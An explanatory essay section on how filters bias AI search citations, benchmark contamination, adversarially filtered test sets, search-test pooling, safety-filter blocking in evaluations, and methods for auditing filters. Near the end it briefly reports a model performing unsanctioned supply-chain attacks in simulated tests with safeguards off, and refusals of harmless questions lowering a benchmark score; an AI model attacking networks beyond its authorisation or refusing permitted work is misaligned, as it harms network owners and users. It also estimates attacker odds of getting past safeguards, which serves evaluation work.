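AI search products such as Google's AI Overviews combine these steps at a much larger scale. They turn a question into search queries, fetch pages, and write an answer with citations. Outsiders can usually see only the citations. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) summarises earlier audits, which found commercial and geographic biases in the sources, news citations concentrated on a few outlets, and a strong preference for third-party coverage over companies' own pages. Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini also cite substantially different sources.

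A list of citations doesn't show which step produced a preference. The search may never have found a page, the ranking may have dropped it, or the main model may have read it and not cited it. To separate these steps, *What Drives AI Citations?* tracked the same questions daily for 90 days and replayed them through the engines' APIs, which showed the searches and the ranked pages. Conventional search rankings were a poor guide to what the engines retrieved, so a website owner who checks only a page's position in ordinary search may not know whether AI systems are finding it.

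The main model can add its own preferences when it writes the answer. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that biases in the choice of sources grow at this step. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) proposes separate measures of how often a page is selected and how much it influences the answer, since a cited page may contribute almost nothing. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues tested language models with news articles from 2024 and found that the models cited left-leaning sources more.

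The last step can also counteract the retriever's bias toward machine-written text. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* tested three models on sources labelled as written by a person or an AI, and found that the models could favour those labelled as human. Most web pages have no such label, so this may do little to offset the retriever's bias.

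### Whether searching again helps

An AI agent can search, read the results and search again. If each search had an independent 80% chance of finding the evidence, three searches would find it 99% of the time. With the earlier values of a1 and a0, accuracy would rise from 78% to almost 90%.

But repeated searches of the same index aren't independent. If a retriever misses the evidence for 20 of 100 questions, and no phrasing of the query would find it for 15 of them, further searches could raise recall to at most 85% and accuracy to at most 81%. The agent may also stop searching if the first results contain a plausible wrong answer.

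The closest evidence comes from *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether having a language model rewrite queries before a single search reduces retrievers' preferences for short text, early answers, exact wording and repetition. The researchers measured each preference in six retrievers with a t-statistic, the average difference in score between two versions of a document divided by the uncertainty in that average. Simple rewriting cut the statistic's typical size by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02. The preference for short documents remained the strongest, and rewriting failed when the researchers set several preferences against the right document at once.

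The 54% drop overstates how much simple rewriting weakened the preference. A t-statistic falls when the preference weakens or the scores get noisier, and Goyal and colleagues found that simple rewriting lowered it mainly by making the scores noisier. Having the language model write an imaginary answer and searching with that text lowered the statistic by only 20% to 30%, but did more to weaken the link between a document's surface features and its score. Noise could still help an agent that searches many times, since a passage has to reach the top k only once, but Goyal and colleagues didn't test such agents.

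Changing the kind of search is probably more effective than rephrasing the question. Valentini and colleagues found that three dense retrievers tended to favour the same documents, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7, so replacing one with another may still miss many of the same documents. Keyword search fails in different cases, as the LIMIT results show. An agent could also follow links or open a whole document instead of relying on the passages the retriever picked. In the opening patio example, an agent that read all the restaurant's reviews would find the one about lamps, but it would lose most of the savings that led Yelp to filter the text.

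### How machine-written text could crowd an index

If retrievers favour machine-written pages, the effect could build up over time. People and AI systems write new pages based on what a search returns, and search engines then index those pages. Dai and colleagues warned that human-written content might gradually become inaccessible.

A rough calculation shows how fast this could happen in the worst case. In the test on scientific claims, ANCE put machine-written documents first 1.6 times as often as human-written ones. Suppose 10% of an index is machine-written, the retriever multiplies the ratio of machine-written to human-written pages by 1.6, and each new generation of the index has the same mix as the pages returned from the previous one. The machine-written share would rise to 15% after one generation and about 55% after five. The share would grow more slowly in practice because real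 indexes keep their old pages, like the old balls in Ensign and colleagues' urn, and because many people write without searching first. BM25 also put human-written documents first more often in the same test.

The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. Several experiments support the claim that retrievers trained on relevance judgments favor machine-written text, but many of these retrievers date from 2020 to 2023, and commercial search engines don't disclose which ones they use. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found machine-written pages among the sources cited by all four AI search engines it audited. The 35 websites with the most machine-written content accounted for 24.7% of it, so most came from other sites. Much of the machine-written content from government websites came from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

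An audit like this can't show whether the engines favor machine-written pages or the web contains many of them. The experiments each searched a fixed collection, so they didn't test whether the machine-written share grows from one generation to the next. The feedback loop is therefore a plausible prediction that hasn't been observed in these studies.

Machine-written pages can also crowd out human ones when the retriever has no preference between them, because k is fixed and machine-written pages are easy to produce. If one person's page and 30 machine-written paraphrases of it compete for ten places, a retriever that favors none of them returns the original only 32% of the time. Removing the retriever's bias wouldn't prevent this, but removing near-duplicates from the index might.

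## Filters in test sets and benchmark scores

Much of the evidence in the earlier sections consists of benchmark scores, which also depend on filters. Filters affect which questions are included in a test, which of them end up in a model's training data, and which ones the model gets to answer.

### Leaked questions in training data

Many benchmark questions are on the public web, often with their answers. A model trained on them may memorize them, which raises its score without making it better at the subject. Researchers call the presence of such questions in training data *contamination*. A quality classifier can increase contamination, because an exam question with a worked solution closely resembles the text some classifiers select.

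Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English language models. They took 15 questions from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school maths problems) and 10 from GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and turned each into a short document with the question, any answer choices and the solution. Then they mixed the 35 documents with 99,965 web pages and had four quality classifiers rank all 100,000.

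DCLM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank the questions high, but the Gaperon classifier, which Godey and colleagues built for their own models, did not noticeably favour them. They attribute the difference to the training data. DCLM's question-and-answer examples and FineWeb-Edu's ratings of educational value both favour text that resembles a test, while the Gaperon classifier was trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness.

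If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, the overall pass rate is 0.05. A leaked question that always passes has a pass rate of 1, so by the selection formula its share of the data grows by a factor of 1/0.05, or 20, which is the maximum for a filter this strict. DCLM's actual dataset kept about a tenth of the text, which would give a factor of about 10.

If a developer filters a fixed set of pages and trains once on what remains, the leaked question appears in training as many times as it would have without the filter, but among a twentieth as much other text. If the developer filters a larger crawl to get the original amount of text, or repeats the filtered text, the question also appears more times.

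The experiment used few questions, and the documents contained nothing but those questions. On a real website, a leaked question might be one line in a long page of advertisements and comments, and the classifier would score the whole page.

Godey and colleagues also searched for MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 1 and OLMo 2, two predecessors of Olmo 3. They found 24% of the questions verbatim in OLMo 2's data and 1% in OLMo 1's. OLMo 2's data included pages from DCLM, some of them from a website that had posted a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations. OLMo 1's filter used a different classifier. The difference in matches is consistent with the hidden-question experiment, but the two training sets also differed in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the classifier.

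The researchers describe both percentages as estimates. Their search missed leaked questions with slightly different formatting. It also counted some questions that probably hadn't leaked, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", which could come from almost any quiz.

### How much leaked questions raise scores

All ten models that Godey and colleagues tested did better on the MMLU questions they had found in OLMo 2's data than on the rest, by 3.8 to 8.5 percentage points. The gap for OLMo 2's own 7-billion-parameter model was 6.2 points, about average for the group. Memorisation could explain this pattern if the other models were trained on the same websites, but the matched questions may also be easier. Godey and colleagues warn that their data can't separate these explanations.

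Even if leakage caused OLMo 2's entire 6.2-point advantage on 24% of the questions, it would add only about 1.5 points to the model's total score, assuming the search found most of the leaked questions.

HellaSwag allows a slightly better comparison. It takes many of its questions from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. For about a fifth of those questions, the researchers found the correct ending in OLMo 2's training data, following the same sentence as in the test. OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model scored 4.3 points higher on these than on WikiHow questions in general. For the seven other models, the difference ranged from 0.5 to 2.6 points. Their results give an idea of how much easier the matched questions are, so the excess for OLMo 2 is some evidence of memorisation. Averaged over the whole test, that excess is a few tenths of a point.

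In 2025, Bordt and colleagues found that leaked test questions had little or no effect on *overtrained* models, which are trained on far more text than is most efficient for their size. Most leading models are overtrained. *The Contamination Paradox* tries to reconcile this finding with experiments in which leaked questions raised scores a lot. It argues that memorisation depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss). The incentive depends on the test's share of the training data. A million tokens of test questions make up one part in a million of a trillion-token training set, but only one part in 15 million of a 15-trillion-token set.

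A quality filter has the opposite effect, because it raises the share of leaked questions. If it raises that share by a factor of 20, leaked questions would make up one part in 750,000 of the larger set, slightly more than in the smaller set without a filter. So the finding on overtrained models is reassuring only if it holds at the concentration of test questions left after filtering.

Deliberate contamination gives an idea of the most that contamination can raise benchmark scores. Godey and colleagues continued training a partly trained model on a mix that included the test sets of common benchmarks. The model reached competitive scores, but its writing got moderately worse. Even when test sets made up 75% of the mix, it beat comparable open models by only a reasonable margin.

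The researchers had also chosen not to remove leaked questions from their ordinary training data. They expected people to compare their models with others whose developers hadn't cleaned their data thoroughly, and saw no clear advantage in cleaning their own. A developer who picks a quality classifier by its benchmark results faces a similar incentive. In the hidden-question experiment, the classifiers known for producing high scores from little data generally also ranked test questions highest. Some of their advantage is probably real, because text that explains how to solve problems is useful training data, but developers can't tell how much from a benchmark score.

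### Tests built from models' mistakes

A benchmark becomes less useful once most models answer nearly every question correctly. One remedy is to use a model as a filter and keep only the questions that are hard for it.

HellaSwag is an early example. Each question gives the start of a description and four possible endings, one real and three machine-written. An earlier version of the test, SWAG, seemed hard until Google's BERT model scored over 86% on it. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT could score almost 75% on SWAG without seeing the start of the description, so it must have been detecting something in how the false endings were written.

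"HellaSwag: Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?" made a harder test by generating many false endings with a better language model, OpenAI's first GPT. It trained BERT on part of the data to tell real endings from false ones, then ran BERT on the rest and replaced the false endings that BERT spotted easily. It repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. People then removed false endings that sounded plausible. On the finished test, humans scored 95.6% and the largest version of BERT scored 47.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

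BERT had the highest score of any model on HellaSwag, even though the test had been made hard for BERT. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the test had become hard for every other model too. But BERT could have led by more on a neutral test. Its lead over an older system was about 27 points on SWAG and 14 points on HellaSwag. The smaller lead doesn't prove that HellaSwag was unfair to BERT, because scores also bunch together as they approach the level of guessing.

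In a simple example of this penalty, models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and there are 100 questions that both get wrong. If a developer keeps only the questions A got wrong, the new test has 200 questions, and A scores 0% on it while B scores 50%. Filtering with B instead would reverse the scores, even though the two models are equally accurate on the full set.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how filtering test sets affects model rankings, using 18 models and four existing datasets. They used a model to turn questions into vectors, trained many simple classifiers on those vectors, and removed the test questions that most classifiers answered correctly. They repeated this with each of the 18 models in turn and compared the models' rankings before and after filtering.

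Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the researchers used that same model as the filter. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. No model rose.

The rankings also became unstable when the filter was a strong model. On one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The scores were so close together and so near chance that a few lucky guesses could move a model up several places.

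In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each question, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed on the questions that remained. Some of those questions may be difficult, and others may be ambiguous or have the wrong label. A model that gives a sensible answer to a mislabelled question is marked wrong, so the filter tends to keep the question. This is one reason to have people check a test after filtering. *Humanity's First Exam* did this and dropped 115 of 251 families in an audit.

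*Humanity's First Exam* avoids the most direct form of unfairness because 16 of the 18 models in its main results came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions. They used five models to select the starting questions and seven to select the variants. The newer models could still inherit weaknesses from their predecessors. Of the seven filter models, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so if models from the same company share weaknesses, the filtering would tend to help OpenAI. OpenAI's models took the top two places, though they may just be better at these questions.

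The filter was also less strict than it sounds. Five models tried each starting question four times, and a single failure in those 20 tries was enough for the question to qualify. If each try had an independent 1% chance of failure, a question would still qualify about 18% of the time. This helps explain how a test made entirely of questions that models got wrong can have top scores of 96% to 98%.

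*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a collection of hard questions with answers such as numbers, polynomials and formulas. The organisers accepted a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly, so those five models averaged at most 60% on the accepted questions at the time of submission. The rule doesn't limit other models' scores, so a score of 65% from another model wouldn't show that it is better than the five.

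### Selecting on a noisy measurement

When a developer selects items using a measurement with random error, some qualify by luck. A second measurement will then look different even if nothing has changed. This effect explains much of a well-known puzzle about image recognition.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. To check whether progress on it was real, Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. A decade of competition may have produced models too closely fitted to the old test.

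Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally difficult. They showed each candidate image from the photo site Flickr to about ten people and recorded the share who agreed that the image matched its label, which they called the *selection frequency*. They then chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, use an analogy to explain what went wrong. One pile holds trick coins that always land heads, another holds fair coins, and someone flips every coin ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. These coins have the same record as the trick coins, but the next ten flips of each will give about five heads. Similarly, a confusing Flickr photograph sometimes gets a high selection frequency because the ten people who saw it happened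 to agree. The original ImageNet images had already been through a strict selection, so a high selection frequency for one of them was more likely to be accurate.

The researchers also worked out the size of the effect in a simplified model. Let n be the number of people who rate each image, and let α and β be two numbers that describe how the true selection frequencies of the Flickr images are spread out. The images chosen by matching then behave like a mixture. A fraction

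n / (n + α + β)

of them have the same distribution as the original ImageNet images, and the rest have the same distribution as unselected Flickr images. With α and β both equal to 2, ten raters per image would leave 29% of the new test set no better than a random draw from Flickr. Forty raters would reduce that to 9%. No finite number would bring it to zero.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 people rate each image again. In the original ratings, the new images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones (73% against 71%). Their average was lower in the fresh ratings (80.7% against 85.2%), which means the new test set was harder.

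The average drop in accuracy was 11.7 points. Reweighting the new images to match the old ones on the fresh ratings reduced it to 5.7 points. Those ratings also contained random error, and the researchers tried two ways to correct for it, which gave drops of 4.6 and 3.6 points. By the second estimate, which has a margin of error of 1.5 points, noisy selection explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The rest could come from models fitting the old test too closely or from other differences between the two sets of images.

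The same reasoning applies to questions selected because a model failed them. If the failure was a fluke, the model will probably do better next time, and someone comparing the two results could mistake this for progress. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by using one set of the model's answers to choose the questions and a new set to score it.

### Search tests that judge only some documents

Tests of search systems also filter documents. To calculate a retriever's recall, researchers need to know every relevant document in the collection, but no one can read a million documents for each query. Since the 1990s, the main solution has been *pooling*, in which several systems submit their top results for a query, people judge every document in the combined pool, and researchers treat all other documents as irrelevant.

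Pooling works well if the systems are varied and the pool is deep enough to include most relevant documents. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports a case where it failed. The collection contained about a million news stories, and the pool for each of 50 topics combined the top 55 documents from each of 50 sets of results.

One of those sets came from an unusual system that built its queries from 250 words common in relevant documents for the same topics in an older collection, so it relied less on the words in the topic's title. About 405 of the 2,750 documents it contributed were relevant ones that no other group had found. If the system had not taken part, nobody would have judged those 405 documents and the test would have treated them as irrelevant. Its score on a standard measure of ranking quality would then have been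 0.202 instead of 0.266, a drop of 24%. The same calculation lowered the score by 8% or less for all but one of the other sets of results.

The cause was the size of the collection. Most search systems rank documents that contain the words of the topic's title first. Suppose a topic has 30 such documents in a small collection. A pool that takes the top 55 has room for those and for relevant documents that use other words. In a collection ten times as large, there might be 300 documents with the title words, and they would fill the pool. Drawing on many systems doesn't help much if they all rank those documents first.

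A test like this rewards retrievers that resemble the ones that filled the pool. Suppose only keyword searches had filled the pool in the patio example from the first section. The review about big lamps would probably not have been in it, and a new retriever that found the review would lose points because the test would count it as irrelevant. Pooling can also make recall look too high, because relevant documents that no system found don't count as missed.

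One way to check a pool is to judge a random sample of documents from outside the top results. Soboroff (2007) describes an attempt at this on a much larger web collection. Judges first assessed a shallow pool, and the organisers used those judgments to draw a random sample of further documents. The search systems ranked somewhat differently on the sampled judgments than on the pool.

### When a safety filter blocks part of a test

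A safety filter can also remove questions while a test is running. Suppose a test has 200 questions. A classifier blocks 20 of them, and the main model answers 135 of the other 180 correctly. There are several ways to turn this into a score:

| How blocked questions count | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 135 / 180 | 75.0% |
| As errors | 135 / 200 | 67.5% |
| As correct | 155 / 200 | 77.5% |

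The 67.5% figure measures how often the product gives a correct answer, since someone whose question gets blocked receives no answer. For the main model alone, the test shows only that it would have scored between 67.5% and 77.5% on all 200 questions. The 75% figure is correct for the whole test only if the model would have answered exactly 15 of the 20 blocked questions correctly. There is little reason to expect that, because the classifier didn't choose them at random.

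The gap between the two bounds always equals the share of blocked questions, here 10 percentage points. At launch, about 21% of Claude Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench fell back to another model, so bounds on Fable's own ability would have been about 21 points apart. The bounds don't account for sampling error, which for 180 answers adds roughly 6 points in either direction.

How testers count blocked questions can decide a comparison. If a rival model answers all 200 questions and gets 72% right, it wins if testers count blocked questions as errors and loses if they leave them out. The result doesn't show which of the two main models is more capable, because 72% lies between the bounds.

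A fallback model adds another possible score. If it answers the 20 blocked questions and gets 12 right, the product as a whole scores 147 out of 200, or 73.5%. That score fairly reflects what users get, but it doesn't measure either model on its own.

Even a low rate of blocking can matter if a test requires consistency. The main score in *Humanity's First Exam* is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, so one blocked response out of 16 is enough to fail the family. Safety filters or refusals stopped 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's responses, and counting those as errors lowered its score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues kept the lower figure as the main result because they think a model shouldn't refuse harmless, basic questions. They also reported that only three pairs of neighbouring models would swap places if every response that failed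 without an answer counted as correct, so the choice made little difference to the ranking.

### Testing a different system from the one people use

Testers often reach a model through a developer interface, which is easier to automate than a website but may have different filters, instructions and tools. The organisers of a 2024 test of election questions acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as web chatbots. They considered the results relevant anyway, because many other products use the same interfaces.

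The issue came up again before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and about one in three of Claude's were. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. Reporting results for the same questions separately for each interface would show how much difference the safeguards made.

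Other tests deliberately turn the safeguards off. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's cyber safeguards were disabled throughout, and the institute states that the results don't reflect how the models perform with them on, as in public use.

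AISI had explained the reason for this approach in September, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The classifiers exist to block unauthorised attacks, so testers need to turn them off to find out what the model itself attempts. The calculation for blocked questions leads to the same conclusion. If the classifiers had stopped all 12 runs on the simulated network, the product would have scored 0%, and the main model's ability could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

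A result with the safeguards off is most relevant to people who get past them or have a version without them. Estimating the danger from the public product also requires knowing how often the safeguards fail, including against someone who keeps trying. If they stopped 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from what gets blocked and developers can suspend their accounts, so the actual figure could be higher or lower. Measuring it requires a separate test with the safeguards on.

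## How to measure what a filter removes

Methods for measuring what a filter removes range from counting the lines in its log, which takes minutes, to training a large model twice, which can cost more than all the other methods combined. Most methods require either the removed items or a random sample of the original data, so a developer has to start saving these before anyone asks what the filter removed.

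### Pass rates by group

The easiest check is to compare pass rates between groups of items. It requires a log of the filter's decisions and a way to tell the groups apart that doesn't depend on the filter. OpenAI could group DALL·E 2's training images by their captions because its filters used only the images. Counting keywords across hundreds of millions of captions took a few minutes. Lucy and colleagues had to do more work to extract their groups from website owners' descriptions of themselves.

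A gap in pass rates can have innocent causes. Here is an invented example with requests in two languages:

| | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Blocked | 1,800 (2.0%) | 600 (6.0%) |
| Harmful requests | 900 | 500 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 720 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,080 (1.2%) | 200 (2.1%) |

The log supplies only the first two rows, which make the filter look three times as strict with Portuguese. Someone has to label requests to fill in the other rows. In this case, most of the gap comes from the larger share of harmful requests in Portuguese. Harmless Portuguese requests are still more likely to be blocked, but less than twice as likely.

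Comparing groups by F1, a score that combines precision and recall, can also be misleading when the groups have different shares of true matches. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a paper on working out which companies belong together, has one group of test pairs in which 97.3% are true matches and another in which 10.2% are. A program that answered "yes" to every pair would get an F1 of 98.6 in the first group and 18.5 in the second. The paper therefore compares groups by recall, which depends only on the true matches in each group.

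### Matched pairs

A developer can test whether a filter reacts to a particular feature by making two versions of an item that differ only in that feature and running both through the filter. Pass rates can't show which feature the filter reacts to. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz made such pairs by rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia, and Fayyaz and colleagues tested retrievers with paired documents.

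Suppose a developer writes 1,000 harmless requests in both formal English and slang. The filter blocks only the slang version in 60 pairs, only the formal version in 20, and treats both versions alike in the other 920. Slang therefore raises the chance of a block by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 5.7. Differences in subject matter can't explain the result, because both versions of each request have the same subject.

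When testing how a filter responds to one feature of a text, it is hard to change only that feature. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier to tell apart text from C4 and FineWeb, two public web datasets. It was right 87.4% of the time on the original text. After GPT-4o-mini rewrote all the text, keeping the content and length, a new classifier was still right 79.5% of the time. Also instructing GPT-4o-mini to avoid unnecessary lists and line breaks cut accuracy to 66.0%, so layout evidently accounted for much of the difference. A test of how a filter responds to wording should therefore keep the layout fixed or include a third version that changes only the layout.

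Comparing pairs also doesn't measure how common a feature is. A 4-point penalty for slang removes few requests if hardly anyone uses slang. Developers can also only test features that somebody has thought of.

### Planted items

A developer can also plant items with known labels in the filter's input and count how many get through. Godey and colleagues' hidden exam questions were items of this kind. If each item carries a tag, the developer can see which filter in a chain removed it, and can delete the remaining items before they end up in a training set or usage statistics.

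*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service this way, on harmful and harmless messages in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. It reports 95% intervals for recall and for the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages flagged. It then uses the pessimistic end of both intervals to calculate the precision a moderator could expect if 1%, 5% or 10% of real messages were harmful.

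A small test can make a filter look perfect. If a filter flags none of 100 harmless messages, its measured precision is 100%. But by the Wilson method, which *SITO* uses for its intervals, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.7%. Suppose the rate is 3.7% and the filter catches 90% of harmful messages. In 10,000 real messages, of which 100 are harmful, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 366 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 20%.

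Planted items measure a filter's recall only on harmful items similar to them. People who want to get past a filter disguise their requests, so a test set of plainly worded examples will overstate how many disguised requests the filter catches.

### A classifier that compares passed and original data

A developer who doesn't know which features to check can use a classifier to identify them. The developer draws equal numbers of items from the original data and the data that passed the filter, then trains the classifier to tell which sample each item came from. If its accuracy is no better than 50%, the test has found no selection effect. Otherwise, the items it classifies with the most confidence may suggest what the filter removed.

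High accuracy can have causes other than the filter. Mansour and Heckel's classifier could recognise text from the DCLM dataset partly because DCLM's extraction software put extra line breaks between sentences. Both samples should therefore go through the same processing apart from the filter. Low accuracy doesn't prove that a filter is harmless either. In an example from OpenAI, half of a dataset is cats and half is dogs, and the filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs now make up only a third of the passed data, but a classifier that uses species to tell passed data from unfiltered data can be right just 58% of the time.

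The classifier's output can also provide weights that undo the shift. In the earlier notation, an item of kind x makes up a share p(x) of the original data and p(x)s(x)/E[s] of the passed data, where s(x) is its pass rate and E[s] is the overall pass rate. With equal samples, Bayes' rule gives

P(original | x) = p(x) / (p(x) + p(x)s(x)/E[s])

P(passed | x) = (p(x)s(x)/E[s]) / (p(x) + p(x)s(x)/E[s])

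Here "original" and "passed" mean the sample the item came from. Dividing the first line by the second leaves

P(original | x) / P(passed | x) = E[s] / s(x)

This is called a *density-ratio weight*. Apart from the constant E[s], it is the inverse of the item's pass rate, so it does the same job as the weights for groups A and B earlier, without anyone having to define the groups. For the cats and dogs, with 600 images in each sample:

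| | Original sample | Passed sample | P(original) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 300 | 400 | 300/700 = 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Dogs | 300 | 200 | 300/500 = 0.60 | 1.5 |

Weighting the passed sample gives 400 × 0.75 = 300 cats and 200 × 1.5 = 300 dogs, which restores the original mix. In training, the developer multiplies each image's loss by its weight, so a dog image counts twice as much as a cat image.

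*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026), a physics paper, points out that the ratio must be corrected for any difference in size between the two samples. It also lists several checks, including whether the reweighted data match the target.

A classifier that predicted the filter's decisions perfectly would give useless weights. Most filters always make the same decision about the same image, so every image that passed had a pass rate of exactly 1. The classifier would therefore give them all the same weight, 0.375, and the data would stay two-thirds cats. The classifier needs to be smoother than the filter, meaning that it recognises broad categories such as "dog" but can't predict which dog images the filter would remove. OpenAI used a very simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP for this reason.

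Weighting makes the remaining dog images stand in for the removed ones. If the filter removed images of dogs with bared teeth, counting the images of calm dogs twice restores the number of dog images but not the bared teeth. It is therefore especially useful to check the result against information the classifier didn't use, as OpenAI did with its captions.

Reweighting cannot restore a group that the filter removed entirely, because no items remain to weight. Groups that almost disappear get unstable weights. A classifier probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives 99, so an error of 0.01 can double an item's influence. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) found this instability even in a simple case with one variable.

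### A bypass sample

None of these methods counts a filter's mistakes on real traffic. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper on content moderation, that appeals can provide a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform with a declared target of at most 3% wrongful removals removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 on appeal. If those reversals were justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. The platform could have met its target only if more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified. Confirmed user reports similarly give a minimum for the number of harmful posts the filter missed.

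These bounds can be very loose, since most people don't appeal. To estimate the actual number of errors, a developer needs a bypass sample, a small random share of items that reviewers examine whatever the filter decided. Take a filter that blocks 2% of a million requests. Reviewers label 500 of the blocked requests and 1,000 of the passed ones:

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,000 | 980,000 |
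| Labelled | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful among those labelled | 200 | 2 |
| Estimated harmful in total | 8,000 | 1,960 |
| Estimated harmless in total | 12,000 | 978,040 |

Of the 500 blocks, 300 were wrong, so the filter blocked about 12,000 harmless requests. Its precision is 40%, give or take about 4 points. It caught 8,000 harmful requests and missed about 1,960, so its recall is 8,000 out of 9,960, or 80%.

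The recall figure is very uncertain because it depends on just two harmful requests found in a sample of 1,000. That result is compatible with a true rate from 0.024% to 0.72%, or between about 240 and 7,060 missed requests. The 95% interval for recall therefore runs from about 53% to 97%, even ignoring the smaller uncertainty about the 8,000. A developer who reported only "80%" would hide this range. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, notes that researchers report such uncertainty inconsistently.

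Labelling more blocked requests would hardly help. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) derives the best way to split a fixed number of labels for estimating recall. For this filter, its formula would put about 1,420 of the 1,500 labels on passed requests, leaving only about 80 for estimating precision. The earlier range of 53% to 97% is safer than the 50% to 94% that the paper's interval formula gives with the original split, because that formula assumes at least 5 or 10 items in each cell of the table, and one cell here has only two.

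The same difficulty arose in a real audit. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) judged 27 of 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky to be harmful. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled six of the 27, a recall of 22%. The Wilson interval is about 11% to 41%, so the service probably missed most harmful posts by the researchers' standards, but the exact share is uncertain.

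### Sampling near the threshold

Labelling 10,000 random passes instead of 1,000 would turn up about 20 harmful requests and narrow the interval for recall to about 73% to 87%. The same 10,000 labels can do better if reviewers look harder where misses are likely. Suppose 40,000 of the passed requests scored just below the threshold, and reviewers label one in ten of those but far fewer of the rest:

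| Passed requests | Number | Labelled | Harmful | Each counts for | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 4,000 | 180 | 10 | 1,800 |
| All others | 940,000 | 6,000 | 1 | 157 | 157 |

Each harmful request in the sample is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. Without these weights, finding 181 harmful requests in a sample of 10,000 would lead to an estimate that the filter missed almost 18,000. With them, the estimate is 1,957, about the same as before, and the interval for recall narrows to roughly 75% to 83%.

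This wouldn't work nearly as well with only 1,000 labels. If reviewers spent 600 of them on requests far from the threshold, they would probably find nothing harmful. But finding none in 600 is compatible with a harmful rate of about 0.5%, which would mean the filter missed 4,700 harmful requests. A developer who took the zero as proof that none of the requests far from the threshold were harmful would get an interval that is too narrow.

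Filters can make mistakes far from their thresholds. Singh and colleagues examined 36 harmful posts that Bluesky's automated system had missed. In 22 cases, one of the scores the system uses came moderately close to its threshold. In the other 14, none did, but the image classifier gave high scores in categories that Bluesky's rules ignored. Sampling only near the thresholds would have missed all 14 of these posts.

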